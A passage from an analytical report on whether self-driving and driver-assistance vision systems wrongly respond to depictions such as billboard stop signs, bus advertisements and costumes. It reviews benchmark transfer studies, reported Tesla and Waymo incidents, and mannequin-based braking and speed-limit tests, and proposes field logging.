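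Zhu and colleagues propose filtering out irrelevant objects, including advertisements, by rejecting any image whose description is too far from every template. In their test, this distance clearly separated official signs from other images. But the filter would accept a faithful copy of a stop sign on a billboard, because its description would be close to the template, and would be more likely to reject a crude plywood sign, whose description would be further away.

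### Which hand-held and improvised signs bind a driver

A test of these signs must specify the correct response to each one. Under the Californian and federal manuals, a car should obey the main hand-held signs, which are the flagger's STOP/SLOW paddle and the crossing guard's STOP paddle.

The flagger's paddle is also a useful test of whether a system reads the words on a sign. STOP and SLOW appear on the same octagon, so a system that relies on outline alone would stop when the flagger is waving traffic through slowly. The older Mobileye camera accepted signs in the wrong colours, which suggests that such a mistake is possible. A test should therefore show both faces and count a stop at SLOW as an error.

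The legal force of a stop sign painted on plywood may depend on local law and on whether the person who put it up had authority over the road. Rules about paddles do not settle the question. A road crew's sign can look identical to one a resident painted to slow traffic outside a house, so the test's builders need to record who placed each sign and why. The vehicle should stop for the crew's sign whatever its legal status, but stopping for the resident's sign counts as a false acceptance if that sign has no legal force.

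## Whether benchmark scores predict what cars do on the road

Under the first two views, a model that does better on ImageNet-R or COCO-O should also handle a person in costume or a stop sign painted on plywood better. Under the third view, these scores are a poor predictor of driving, because a car has to disregard many of the pictures it recognises. The views therefore disagree about whether a gain on one kind of unusual image carries over to other kinds, and whether better recognition leads to better driving.

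### Transfer from one benchmark to another

Researchers call a systematic change between training and test images, such as a change in artistic style, a *distribution shift*. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether methods that help with artistic renditions also help when the country, the camera or the size of the object changes.

One of their tests has a model sort shop fronts into 20 types of business. The pictures are cropped from Google Street View images, which resemble what a car's camera records. The researchers trained networks on 200,000 images from the United States, Canada and Mexico, all taken in 2019 with a new camera system. They then changed one condition at a time. The table shows the share of shop fronts that each network got wrong.

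| Training of ResNet-50 | Same conditions | Older camera | Images from 2017 | Shops in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| With style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 59.3% |
| With DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |
| With AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |

All three augmentation methods had lowered the error on renditions by five or six points. Here, style transfer and DeepAugment raised the error slightly in every test, and AugMix lowered it by about a point at most. The change of camera added little error, so there was little for any method to remove. The move to France doubled the error, and no method helped much. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shops differ in architecture and design, which these augmentations may not be varied enough to imitate. They could keep each version of the dataset for only 30 days, so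 they tested only augmentation on it. Larger networks or more pretraining might have done better in France.

In a second test, the model has to name every garment in photographs of clothing. The training images show medium-sized, partly hidden garments, and eight test sets change the size, the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of the garment is visible. The model doesn't place boxes, so mAP here measures only the labels. ResNet-50 had an mAP of 77.6 under the training conditions and averaged 55.1 over the eight changed sets. It scored lowest on small garments (39.4) and heavily hidden ones (41.2).

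No method raised the score on small garments above 40.0, and style transfer lowered it to 37.6. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave the best average, 58.3, but it raised that average and the score under the training conditions by the same 3.2 points, so the gap between them did not shrink. A larger network, ResNet-152, had narrowed the gap between photographs and renditions but did not narrow this one. Recognizing clothes differs greatly from detecting pedestrians, but distant pedestrians are small and parked cars often hide parts of them, so the two changes that lowered scores most in this test are common on the road.

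The researchers collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken, and every method that helped with computer-made blur and noise also helped with these. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error from 58.7% to 51.7%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which had barely helped with renditions, cut it to 54.8%. A benchmark can evidently predict how well methods handle a real problem when both degrade images in the same way, but methods can rank differently on blur and on artwork.

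In the 2020 preprint of the study, Hendrycks and colleagues hypothesized that robustness is "multivariate", meaning that no single property of a model determines how well it handles every natural shift. If they are right, a developer can't use an ImageNet-R score to show that a model handles unexpected inputs in general. The published version omits the word but still recommends testing on several shifts at once.

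The networks in the study are old, and most are variants of ResNet-50. Models trained on images from the whole web learn from many countries, cameras and styles, and may well improve on several shifts together. Some evidence for this comes from sign recognition, where networks that Zhao and colleagues trained on signs from many countries did well on regions missing from their training data. A direct test for driving would score a range of detectors on COCO-O and then on street footage with murals, statues and people in costume. If the two rankings agreed, developers could use COCO-O alone to choose between detectors.

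### From web images to a moving car

ImageNet-R presents each object under favourable conditions. Graduate students removed images that contained more than one of the labelled objects. The researchers chose classes partly because artwork of them was easy to find, which favoured strawberries over radiators, and partly so that a wrong answer would be a glaring mistake. COCO-O is closer to a street scene, with about four labelled objects per image, but its images also come from the web rather than from a car's camera.

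Objects on the road often appear much smaller in a car's camera than objects do in benchmark images. A standard ResNet-50 takes in an image 224 pixels wide, and the object may fill most of it. In the camera assumed earlier, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 75-centimetre-wide stop sign appears 30 pixels wide at 50 metres and 18 pixels wide at 84 metres, the braking distance calculated earlier for 45 mph.

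A car's cameras also capture each object many times, which can make a weak detector look better or a good one look worse. Suppose a detector finds a person in a mascot costume in only 30% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the person in ten consecutive frames would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the same detector mistakes a poster for a person in 1% of frames, and the poster stays in view for 200 frames, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real frames are not independent, since each looks much like the one before, so mistakes tend to come in runs. Developers can also require several detections in a row before the car reacts. That would remove many of the false alarms but delay the response to the person in costume.

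A benchmark for detectors leaves out the car's other sensors and its planner, which may not slow down for a figure well away from the car's path. Reports of what cars did on real roads are valuable because they cover the whole system.

### Reported incidents

Six reported cases involve something that looked like a sign, a traffic light or a person. Four involved depictions, and two involved *lookalikes*, such as a logo that resembles a sign but is not a picture of one.

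| When | Car | Object | Kind of object | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Tesla | Burger King sign | lookalike | video |
| 2020 | Tesla | letters on Coop flags | lookalike | video |
| 2020 | Tesla | radio host on a bus | depiction of a person | video |
| 2021 | Tesla | stop sign on a billboard | depiction of a sign | photograph and video |
| 2024 | Waymo | stop sign on a T-shirt | depiction of a sign | several videos |
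| unknown; reported in 2026 | not named | film actors on a bus | depiction of people | spoken account |

### Logos and letters that resemble signs

In April 2020, Tesla began sending owners a trial version of a feature that stops the car at traffic lights and stop signs, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs*. Rapier, in *Tesla's Autopilot confused a Burger King sign for a stop sign*, traces the Burger King story to a YouTube video that a driver apparently posted on 10 May. The driver says that each time he comes over a certain hill, the car tries to stop for a Burger King sign further down. He says it announces that it is stopping for traffic control "over and over again, and then it figures it out".

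Teslarati suggested that the logo's shape was the likely cause. But the driver inferred the cause from where the car slowed down, and a real sign nearby or an error in stored map data could also have made it slow down there. Neither Electrek nor Rapier quotes a response from Tesla.

Burger King turned the video into a one-day promotion on 23 June, giving a free burger to owners who posted a photograph of their car at a restaurant. The company therefore had an interest in the story, and The Next Web wondered whether to believe it. Cannes Lions (2021), an advertising festival, published the campaign's own estimate of at least 100 million impressions. But the driver's video is six weeks older than the advertisement and had just over 1,000 views by then, so the campaign probably did not invent the error. Electrek noticed that none of the owners who took part had reproduced the error. This is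 weak evidence that it was rare, because taking part required only a photograph, not a test drive.

The story was also exaggerated in at least one retelling. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. According to its AI-generated summary, *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, the car slowed down and stopped, but the driver said it only began to stop before continuing.

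The second lookalike was a pair of flags outside a Coop petrol station. Schrader (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*, describes a Reddit user's video in which a Tesla Model 3 displays traffic lights where the flags are. The flags carry the word "coop" in rounded red and orange letters. The displayed lights flicker between red and yellow as the wind moves the flags, and appear when the letters are easiest to read. The cause is much clearer than in the Burger King case, because the display changed along with the flags while everything else stayed the same. Schrader describes only the display, so the video is evidence that the car mislabelled the flags but not that it braked for them. Her article includes no response from Tesla.

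In both cases the system misidentified what was in view. Better recognition should reduce such mistakes, since a car that could read "Burger King" on a sign would be less likely to stop for it. The cases therefore support the first two views more than the third.

### Pictures of stop signs

The billboard case is different because the car correctly recognised what the picture showed. Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking hard on the same stretch of road, and after a few drives he noticed a billboard there showing a stop sign. He posted a picture on 14 April 2021. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes his follow-up video, in which the car slows from 35 mph to a complete stop. The billboard was a reminder to stop for school buses, and it showed the sign next to a police officer who would have been about 20 feet tall at that scale.

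Repeated braking at one spot rules out a random glitch, but a map error there remains possible. Driving past with the billboard covered would have shown whether the billboard or the map was to blame. The billboard is the more likely cause, because Nassi and colleagues had already made a Tesla on a closed road stop for a sign shown in an advertisement. Neither Futurism nor Jalopnik reports a response from Tesla.

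Jalopnik's writer was impressed that the car could recognise a stop sign on an unlit billboard, and criticised it only for treating the sign as real. He also warned that fixing this by teaching cars to ignore signs on billboards might make them ignore a real stop sign standing in front of one.

The same writer once fooled a Mazda's sign-recognition system with a misspelled sign he had made with marker pens. This was a single informal trial, but it tested a production car with a hand-made sign. Tolerance for spelling mistakes would help when a road crew puts up a plywood sign, but it would do harm when a prankster puts one up.

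In 2024, Jason Carr, who makes videos about electric bikes in Arizona, tested whether Waymo's driverless Jaguars would stop for a stop sign on a T-shirt. Carscoops reports that he stepped out from behind parked cars and showed them the shirt, and they stopped. Viewers objected that the cars might have stopped because a man seemed to be walking into the road. Carr then repeated the test from the pavement, and a car stopped again. At night the results were mixed, perhaps because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign.

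The repeat from the pavement only partly answers the objection. A man standing at the kerb and facing the traffic may look as if he is about to cross, whatever he is wearing. The test needed a comparison with the same man in the same place in a plain shirt. Ten passes could be enough, five with each shirt in random order. If the cars stopped on all five passes with the stop-sign shirt and on none with the plain shirt, the probability of that split by chance would be 1 in 252. Carr also chose which clips to publish.

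Carr thinks the cars misidentified him as a construction worker holding a stop sign. Carscoops found this reasonable and thought it made the cars' caution more sensible. Waymo did not immediately respond to the site's request for comment. If Carr is right, the cars applied a useful rule about flaggers too broadly. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* leaves out his explanation and the mixed results at night, and presents the misreading of the shirt as fact.

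### Pictures of people on buses

Two reports concern photographs of people on the sides of buses. The better documented one is from Australia. EFTM's *Ben Fordham can stop Tesla traffic all over town* (2020) describes a Tesla on Autopilot that kept stopping for a bus carrying an advertisement for Ben Fordham's radio show. David Jones, an electronics engineer, shared a video of it on his YouTube channel. According to a tweet that EFTM cites, the car misidentified the picture as a pedestrian about to step out from behind the bus.

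The car may instead have been reacting to the bus, a large vehicle that stops often. It would have been easy to compare the car's response to a second bus with a different advertisement. EFTM blames a "facial recognition feature" but offers no evidence that Autopilot had one or used it here. EFTM also supposes that Tesla was probably looking into the problem, but doesn't quote the company.

The later report attracted more attention but has much less evidence to support it. In early 2026, several outlets reported that a driverless car had made an emergency stop because it mistook life-size pictures of actors on the side of a bus for people in the road. The account comes from John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York, who was one of four experts at a press briefing in London. *Driverless taxis coming to London*, the Science Media Centre's summary of the briefing,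 does not mention the bus, but it lists incidents in earlier trials around the world among the topics, so McDermid may have offered the story as a past example.

Reports of a driverless car braking for a bus advert trace back to *The Telegraph*, which quoted McDermid. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* credits that newspaper and gives no operator, date or place. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 credits the *Express* website and places the stop on a London street. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names Waymo in its headline and takes its quotation from the *Daily Mail*, which took it from *The Telegraph*.

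The article under that headline acknowledges that McDermid did not name Waymo or say when the stop happened. The advertisement was for the 2015 film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* Film posters rarely stay on buses for long, so the stop probably happened around that year. Google's self-driving project did not take the name Waymo until December 2016. The article links the story to Waymo because the company was about to begin trials in London, and attributes the stop to pressure over how Waymo's cars behave near school buses. That explanation has no support if the car belonged to someone else.

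None of these outlets identifies a witness or refers to a video or vehicle log, so readers can't tell whether the car braked for the actors, for the bus or for a real person nearby. The outlets also don't name an operator, so there is no company response. Antena 3 quotes a Waymo executive, but only on the company's plans for Britain. The story is plausible, because a standard detector has made the same mistake with a bus advertisement in research, but it is not evidence about any car on the road in 2026.

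### What a viral video leaves out

A good video can establish that a car is capable of a mistake. Weedman's is enough to refute any claim that Teslas of 2021 never braked for billboards, and it gives testers a scene to reproduce. It can't establish how often the mistake happens, because nobody films the cars that pass a billboard without incident. The number of videos that appear depends on three things:

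expected videos = *N* × *e* × *s*

where *N* is the number of times a car passes such an object, *e* the share of those passes on which it makes a mistake, and *s* the share of mistakes that someone films and posts. Suppose that *N* is 10 million. If a car errs once in 1,000 passes and people post one mistake in 10,000, one video appears. If it errs once in 100,000 passes and people post one mistake in 100, one video also appears. The error rates differ by a factor of 100, and the public record is the same.

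The four Tesla cases and one confirmed Waymo case can't be used to compare the two companies, because Tesla had sold cars to a great many people, any of whom might have a camera running, while Waymo ran a much smaller fleet in a few cities. The Tesla cases also date from 2020 and 2021, before the company moved to an end-to-end design, so they are weak evidence of how its current cars behave.

The videos are also skewed towards one kind of error, since all six cases show cars reacting to something they should have ignored. Drivers notice at once when their car stops for a burger sign, and the mistake is funny. If the car drives past a hand-painted stop sign, a passenger may not notice anything to film unless there is a crash. The lack of viral videos of false rejections therefore doesn't show that they are rare.

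Public accounts of road incidents can get even basic facts wrong. Elliott, in *‘Driverless’ taxi crashes into London crime scene as detectives probe double stabbing*, reports on a Waymo car that drove through police tape in Harlesden in April 2026. Waymo said that a human had been driving and had been suspended. The company has an interest in that answer, but it also has the vehicle's records, which the people who shared the footage did not. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric*, describes people jumping to a similar conclusion in June. A photograph taken after a collision between a Waymo and a motorbike convinced many of them that autonomous vehicles are dangerous, although it did not show who caused the collision.

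The University of Copenhagen (2023) describes a study in which Barry Brown and two colleagues analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. The footage averages about 15 minutes per video, long enough to include plenty of uneventful driving. The researchers studied how the cars behaved in particular situations and did not aim to estimate error rates. People had chosen which drives to upload, so even a careful count of errors in these videos would not give the rate for ordinary driving. Estimating that rate requires a record of every encounter, including the uneventful ones.

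### Whether better recognition could cause more needless stops

If a car can recognise a picture and still do the wrong thing, as the billboard and the T-shirt suggest, training on more artwork could give it more pictures to brake for. This is an inference from how the software works, and the incidents above do not prove it. A simple model shows when it would hold:

false acceptance rate = *r* × (1 − *d*)

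where *r* is the share of depictions in which the system recognises a sign or a person, and *d* is the share of those that it then correctly disregards. Suppose that a detector recognises 20% of the cartoon people on billboards and a later stage disregards half of them. The car wrongly accepts 10% of the cartoons. If new training raises recognition to 80% and the later stage stays the same, it accepts 40%. To get back to 10%, the later stage would have to disregard 87.5% of the cartoons it receives.

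More artwork in the training data should make the most difference for cartoons, sketches and other images that detectors now tend to miss. It should make little difference for printed photographs and faithful copies of stop signs, so it probably would not have changed much for Weedman's car.

Two of the incidents fit the model, though neither is strong evidence. The Burger King video appeared within weeks of Tesla's stop-sign feature, which made it possible for the cars to stop for false signs as well as real ones. Carr's T-shirt worked less reliably in the dark, when it was presumably harder to recognise.

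The inference may not hold, because it assumes that *d* stays the same while *r* rises, and training on artwork with captions that identify it as drawn might improve both. Better recognition should also reduce mistakes with lookalikes, so the total number of needless stops could fall even if cartoons caused more of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues often found that a gain on one test did not appear on another, which is a reason not to count on *d* improving by itself. Developers could test the inference for a particular car by training two versions of its detector, one with additional artwork, and running both past the same billboards, murals, people in costume and hand-painted signs, with the rest of the software unchanged. If the version trained on more artwork responded to more of the real people and signs but also braked for more of the billboards, the inference would be correct for that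 car.

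## What existing vehicle tests measure with mannequins and sign-reading drives

Carmakers use standard tests to check whether their cars brake for people and read speed limits. The braking tests use mannequins because a car that failed could kill a real person. A mannequin is a clothed sculpture of a pedestrian, so a car passes by responding to a likeness as it would to a person.

The tests come from four documents. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) is part of a voluntary safety rating for new cars in Europe. ISO 19206-2 (2018), an international standard, specifies the pedestrian mannequins. FMVSS 127 is the US federal standard for automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when it detects a likely collision. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) covers intelligent speed assistance, which works out the current speed limit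 and helps the driver keep to it.

| Document | Legal force | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP protocol | voluntary rating | version 1.2, July 2026 |
| ISO 19206-2 | specification that other rules adopt | 2018 edition current, revision begun |
| FMVSS 127 | US law | adopted May 2024, amended November 2024, not yet compulsory |
| Regulation 2021/1958 | EU law | in force |

### How a mannequin imitates a pedestrian

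ISO 19206-2 defines an adult and a child mannequin by size, shape and how they reflect signals. It also covers how to check those properties and what the moving platform under the mannequin must do. The organisations that run the tests set the speeds, positions and pass marks. The standard is intended for the sensors in common use in 2018 and, where possible, later ones. In October 2024, ISO registered a project to revise it, but Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol still specifies the 2018 edition.

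According to VSI Labs (2020), a company that tests driver-assistance technology, Euro NCAP's targets must work for cameras, lidar and radar (at both 24 and 77 GHz). The requirement is meant to keep the test fair whichever sensors a car uses.

Radar needs particular care, because a figure can look human to a camera and return the wrong echo. Engineers describe the strength of an echo by the *radar cross-section*, the area that would return the same echo if it scattered the radar's power evenly in all directions. For a given radar,

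echo power ∝ *σ* / *R*⁴

where *σ* is the radar cross-section and *R* the distance. If a mannequin had half the cross-section of a person, its echo at 40 metres would be as weak as a person's at about 48 metres, and the test would be harder than the road. Schubert, Kunert and colleagues, in *Human RCS measurements and dummy requirements*, therefore measured the cross-sections of real people to work out what a mannequin should match.

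Euro NCAP's *AEB Pedestrian* describes a mannequin with jointed limbs that copy a human walk. Moving legs affect what radar detects as well as what cameras see, because motion changes the frequency of the radar echo by 2*vf*/*c*, where *v* is the speed towards the radar, *f* the radar's frequency and *c* the speed of light. If a leg swings towards a 77 GHz radar 2 metres per second faster than the body, its echo shifts by about 1 kHz more than the body's.

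A mannequin built this way has depth and a plausible height, and it walks, so it would pass most of the checks that can distinguish a poster from a person. Body heat is one of the few remaining differences, and testers can imitate that too. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* describes tests with mannequins heated to resemble a human body on a thermal camera. The company sells thermal cameras, and in its report only the car fitted with one passed all the night-time tests. A car that used heat to tell people from statues could reasonably classify an unheated mannequin as a statue.

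### Braking tests in Europe and the United States

In one of Euro NCAP's tests, an adult mannequin walks at 5 km/h from the near side of the road into the path of a car travelling at 10 to 60 km/h. In another, it runs from the far side at 8 km/h. A child mannequin comes out from behind parked vehicles. In other tests, an adult mannequin walks along the lane ahead of the car or crosses a road the car is turning into. The tests vary where on its front the car would hit the mannequin if it did not react.

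The manufacturer predicts the result for every combination of speed and impact point, and the laboratory checks a few at random. For most pedestrian tests, the score depends on how fast the car is moving when it hits the mannequin. At a test speed of 60 km/h, avoiding the collision earns full marks, an impact at up to 10 km/h earns three-quarters, and an impact above 30 km/h earns nothing. Pedestrian tests are worth 10 of the protocol's 60 points, and cyclist tests, which also use a mannequin, are worth another 10.

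The US standard, FMVSS 127, uses the same kind of figure. It defines the "pedestrian test mannequin" by reference to a separate set of specifications, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The copy of those specifications on CustomsMobile describes the adult version as a device that simulates a pedestrian's appearance and radar cross-section. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the rule incorporates the 2018 edition of ISO 19206-2.

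FMVSS 127 will require new cars sold in the United States to respond to a mannequin. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the rule in November 2024, partly to correct an error in the test with an obstructed pedestrian. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-mannequin maker 4activeSystems, gives the compliance date as 1 September 2029. VBOX Automotive, which supplies test equipment, says that a car must pass every run at the first attempt, and it expects the rule to be revised. Both companies sell to manufacturers preparing for the tests, so their accounts are less authoritative than NHTSA's.

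### What happens if a car recognises the mannequin as a mannequin

A car designed to ignore lifeless figures might also ignore the test mannequin. Under Euro NCAP's rules, it would then lose more than the pedestrian points, because a car earns no points under the protocol unless it at least warns or brakes for a mannequin walking in from the near side, by day and by night, at car speeds from 10 km/h.

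The conflict is smaller than it seems, because a car should also avoid hitting a statue in its lane. Software that correctly labelled the mannequin "not a person" should still brake, because a solid object is moving into the car's path. The label causes trouble if the software predicts from it that the figure will stay where it is.

The near-side test shows how much that mistake would cost. The mannequin starts 4 metres from the point where it would meet the middle of the car. At 5 km/h it needs at least 2.9 seconds to get there, which gives a car that expects it to keep walking plenty of time. Suppose instead that the car treats the figure as a statue until it enters the car's path. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the mannequin then has 0.9 metres left to walk, which takes 0.65 seconds. At 60 km/h the car is 10.8 metres away. Even with instant full braking on a surface with a friction coefficient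 of 0.9, the impact speed would be

√(16.7² − 2 × 0.9 × 9.81 × 10.8) ≈ 9.3 m/s

or about 34 km/h, which scores nothing.

A well-designed system should not make this mistake, since a figure that starts walking is not behaving like a statue. The mannequin walks or runs in all of the protocol's pedestrian scenarios, so a car could ignore every motionless figure, including posters and statues, and still score well. That car might also ignore a person standing still in the road, and these scenarios would not reveal it.

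### Whether a car that stops for mannequins also stops for people

A car could also do well on mannequins and worse on people, which would be more worrying. The standard fixes the mannequin's shape, and the test track is a controlled setting, so a developer can collect as much footage of both as it likes. If that footage is used for training, the test suffers from domain contamination, as the artwork benchmarks did for CLIP.

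Euro NCAP's own account of its 2026 changes, *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, warns that systems optimised for narrow tests may score highly but do worse under small, realistic variations. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, cites studies of real crashes in which driver-assistance systems had only a limited effect on collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. It also cites tests in which performance fell when the scene contained more objects and road users or more varied clothing.

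That evidence doesn't show that the mannequin is the cause, because real crashes also differ from track tests in lighting, weather, speed and clutter, any of which could explain a limited effect. Isolating the mannequin's role requires comparing how well the same car detects mannequins and people, and published comparisons with detection rates for both are hard to find. The radar measurements by Schubert and colleagues compare only one physical property, so a camera-based detector could still respond differently to a plastic face than to a real one.

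Researchers could make this comparison safely by recording what a car detects without driving it at anyone. They could place a volunteer and a mannequin, dressed in the same clothes, in turn at the same spots beside a closed road and log the distance at which the car first labels each one a pedestrian. They could also test a bronze statue this way. If the car detected the volunteer and the mannequin at similar distances, the braking tests would be better evidence of how it responds to people. If it detected the mannequin much earlier, some of its score would come from recognizing that mannequin specifically.

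*Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) suggests improving the mannequins with varied clothing, hair and skin colour, less regular paths, and movements such as leaning forward before stepping off. These changes would make it harder to tune a car to one figure. They would also make the mannequins harder to tell from people, so a car that could still tell them apart would be relying on smaller differences.

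The same paper recommends putting real road users into a simulated environment, where they can interact safely with an automated vehicle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of research on how closely tests match real driving, lists 12 studies on the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, including one that placed a real pedestrian in a mixed-reality testbed. The person's movements are real in such a test, but if the car's software receives a computer-generated image of the person, it is still being tested on a rendition.

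### Posters, statues and costumes in the braking tests

Euro NCAP does not allow anything with a silhouette similar to the mannequin's in the general view around the test area. This makes results easier to repeat, but it also excludes posters and statues that a vision system could mistake for real road users.

Since 2026, the rating has included *robustness layers*, which are changes that make a standard test harder, such as added clutter. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists 13 cluttered versions of the pedestrian crossing tests, with objects such as bins, bollards, parked bicycles and sign poles. None has a poster or a statue, but two have a second mannequin standing motionless near the first one's path. The document calls this second mannequin a "stationary pedestrian", though physically it is a clothed statue. A car that stopped early for it would apparently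 lose no points, because the score depends on the car's speed when it hits the walking mannequin.

Petersson and colleagues contributed to this list, and their method helps explain its contents. They looked for objects near the scenes of real collisions, using sources that included police records, insurance files and camera images from 33 crashes involving Volvos. Collision records are a good source of objects that might hide a pedestrian or draw attention away from one, but they contain little about posters that made a car brake needlessly, because such braking rarely ends with a pedestrian being hit. The researchers do say that new tests need careful evaluation of false as well as correct braking.

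A separate layer, "appearance", covers road users whose colour, accessories or shape differ from the standard target, which would include people in costume. The manufacturer submits data from real driving for this layer, and the laboratory does not test it on the track. The robustness layers in the pedestrian tests are together worth one point out of 60, so appearance contributes a tenth of a point if ten layers apply to each test.

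The evidence manufacturers must submit is also modest. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each claimed layer and type of road user. A system that detected only one in ten people in costume could supply three successful clips after about 30 encounters, on average. The template has spaces for detection rates and classification accuracy, but sets no minimum and lets manufacturers withhold commercially sensitive figures. One column is for results on the training dataset, which are weak evidence of how a system handles people who weren't in that dataset.

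Euro NCAP says it wants to check whether a manufacturer has made reasonable efforts to validate the system, not to rank manufacturers by these figures. That is sensible for a rating scheme, which could not test every costume on a track. Field data can also include far more varied people than a set of mannequins. But a car can receive credit for "appearance" without anyone outside the manufacturer knowing how often it misses a person in costume.

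The template also includes a false positive rate, where a false positive is emergency braking for something that does not exist or for an existing object outside the car's path. Braking for a poster beside the road would count. Manufacturers need not separate posters from other causes, and the definition gives no unit, such as errors per thousand kilometres. The rate covers only emergency braking, so it would not include a car that treats a stop sign on a billboard as real and slows to a halt as part of normal driving, as Weedman's Tesla apparently did.

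The main protocol has a stronger provision, which requires the manufacturer to submit a dossier if a car moving at 40 km/h or more reduces its speed by over 35 km/h. The dossier must show that the system has a low false positive rate in real driving. Euro NCAP may then check this with "True Negative" scenarios, in which the right response is not to brake. A photograph of a pedestrian, placed beside an empty lane, would make a good scenario of this kind. However, the provision appears alongside the scoring for head-on collisions between cars, so it may not apply to the pedestrian tests.

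### What a speed-limit drive measures

Regulation 2021/1958 sets test procedures for approving speed-assistance systems before a vehicle type goes on sale. The European Commission attached a catalogue of road signs, arranged by country. For each sign, the catalogue gives the speed that the system should report in each of six vehicle classes, covering cars, buses, vans and lorries. Slovenian sign 2232-2, for example, is listed as 20 km/h for all six, but a sign can also set different limits for a car and a heavy lorry.

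A catalogue of this kind gives testers an agreed answer for each official design, much as the Ohio catalogue did for Zhu and colleagues. Depictions need a different answer. If a number on the back of a lorry states that lorry's maximum speed, or a number in an advertisement is a price, the system should leave the displayed limit unchanged. The Mobileye device failed to do this when it read speed limits from a lottery advertisement.

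On-road driving can expose such errors because real roads contain lorries and advertisements. *Euro NCAP* (2026), from the European road-safety group ETSC, reports that speed assistance has been compulsory for new vehicle types since 2022, and that Euro NCAP's 2026 rating takes independent checks of speed-limit accuracy from the test track on to real roads for the first time. ETSC welcomes the change because drivers benefit from these systems only if the displayed limit is reliable.

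Whether a drive includes a misleading sign depends partly on chance, and misreading one can have little effect on the overall accuracy score. Suppose testers score a system by the share of a 200-kilometre drive on which it shows the right speed limit. A false reading from a billboard that lasts for 500 metres lowers the score by 0.25 percentage points. Following a lorry with a misleading sticker for 10 kilometres could lower it by 5 points, but another car on the same route might never meet that lorry.

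A system that takes speed limits from a stored map can also score well without reading any signs. To measure how a car handles depictions, testers would have to drive behind a lorry with a speed sticker and past a temporary sign missing from the map, and record each response separately. Even then, the results would cover only speed limits, because the catalogue's expected answers are speeds in km/h. They would not show whether a car obeys a flagger's STOP paddle or ignores a stop sign pictured on a billboard.

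## Field data that would verify reliability

Official tests include hardly any posters or statues, and viral videos don't show the cars that drove past one without trouble. A company with a fleet on the road could supply the missing data from its own records. It would have to log every *encounter*, meaning each time a vehicle comes within sensing range of a depiction, even if nothing happens. To catch false rejections, it would also have to log each time a vehicle comes within range of a real person or valid sign that looks unusual, such as a person in a mascot costume or a flagger with a paddle.

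### What to record about each encounter

| Entry | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Object and site | what the object is, where it stands, and which poster or sign design it shows | links repeated passes of the same thing |
| Required response | stop, give way, slow down or carry on | fixes which of the two errors is possible |
| Conditions | distance at which the object came into view, light, weather, anything hiding it | shows where errors cluster |
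| Software | version, and which sensors were working | keeps old and new systems apart |
| Detection | label, confidence and distance at first detection | helps explain an error |
| Vehicle action | speed, braking and steering, and any other reason to slow down | decides whether the car made an error |

Reviewers should decide what the car was required to do before they see what it did. A reviewer who knows that the car drove past a plywood stop sign may be tempted to conclude that the sign had no authority.

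The company should record detection and action in separate entries. A car might label a figure on a bus "pedestrian" for three frames and never slow down, and a car with an end-to-end system may produce no label at all. Cars also slow down near billboards for many reasons, so the company could compare the speed on each pass with its cars' usual speed at the same spot before the poster went up. It should decide in advance what counts as a reaction, for example any unexplained drop of more than 5 km/h.

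Each encounter can produce only one of the two errors, so the company should calculate a separate rate for each. It should divide false acceptances by the number of things the car should ignore, and false rejections by the number of unusual people and signs the car must respond to.

The log could also include human-driven cars passing the same objects. Human drivers presumably miss a flagger now and then, and without knowing how often, it is hard to judge whether a vision system's error rate is good.

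### Finding encounters without the car's own detector

A company could search its logs for every sign and person that the car reported, and have someone check which were pictures. This would find the pictures that fooled the car but miss those it didn't report, so the company couldn't calculate how often pictures fool the car. It would also miss every real person the detector overlooked.

Advertising firms know which poster hung where and when, cities keep records of statues and roadworks, and schools know when their crossing guards work. Matching this information with the cars' GPS tracks shows when a car passed a poster, statue, work zone or crossing guard, whether or not its software detected it. The records won't cover T-shirts, costumes or residents' homemade signs.

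A large vision-language model could look for those by searching stored footage for "a person in costume near a road". The search doesn't have to run in real time, so the four seconds per sign that Zhu and colleagues measured would be acceptable, though it would rule their system out for driving. The second model may miss the same things as the first, particularly if both learned from similar images. For people, the company could also search the raw lidar data for upright, person-sized shapes that the software never reported.

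Having people review randomly chosen footage would be the most neutral way to find encounters, but also the slowest. Assuming a car meets one relevant object per 500 km and averages 40 km/h, a reviewer would watch 12.5 hours of driving for each encounter.

Two independent searches can show how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

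estimated total = *A* × *B* / *C*

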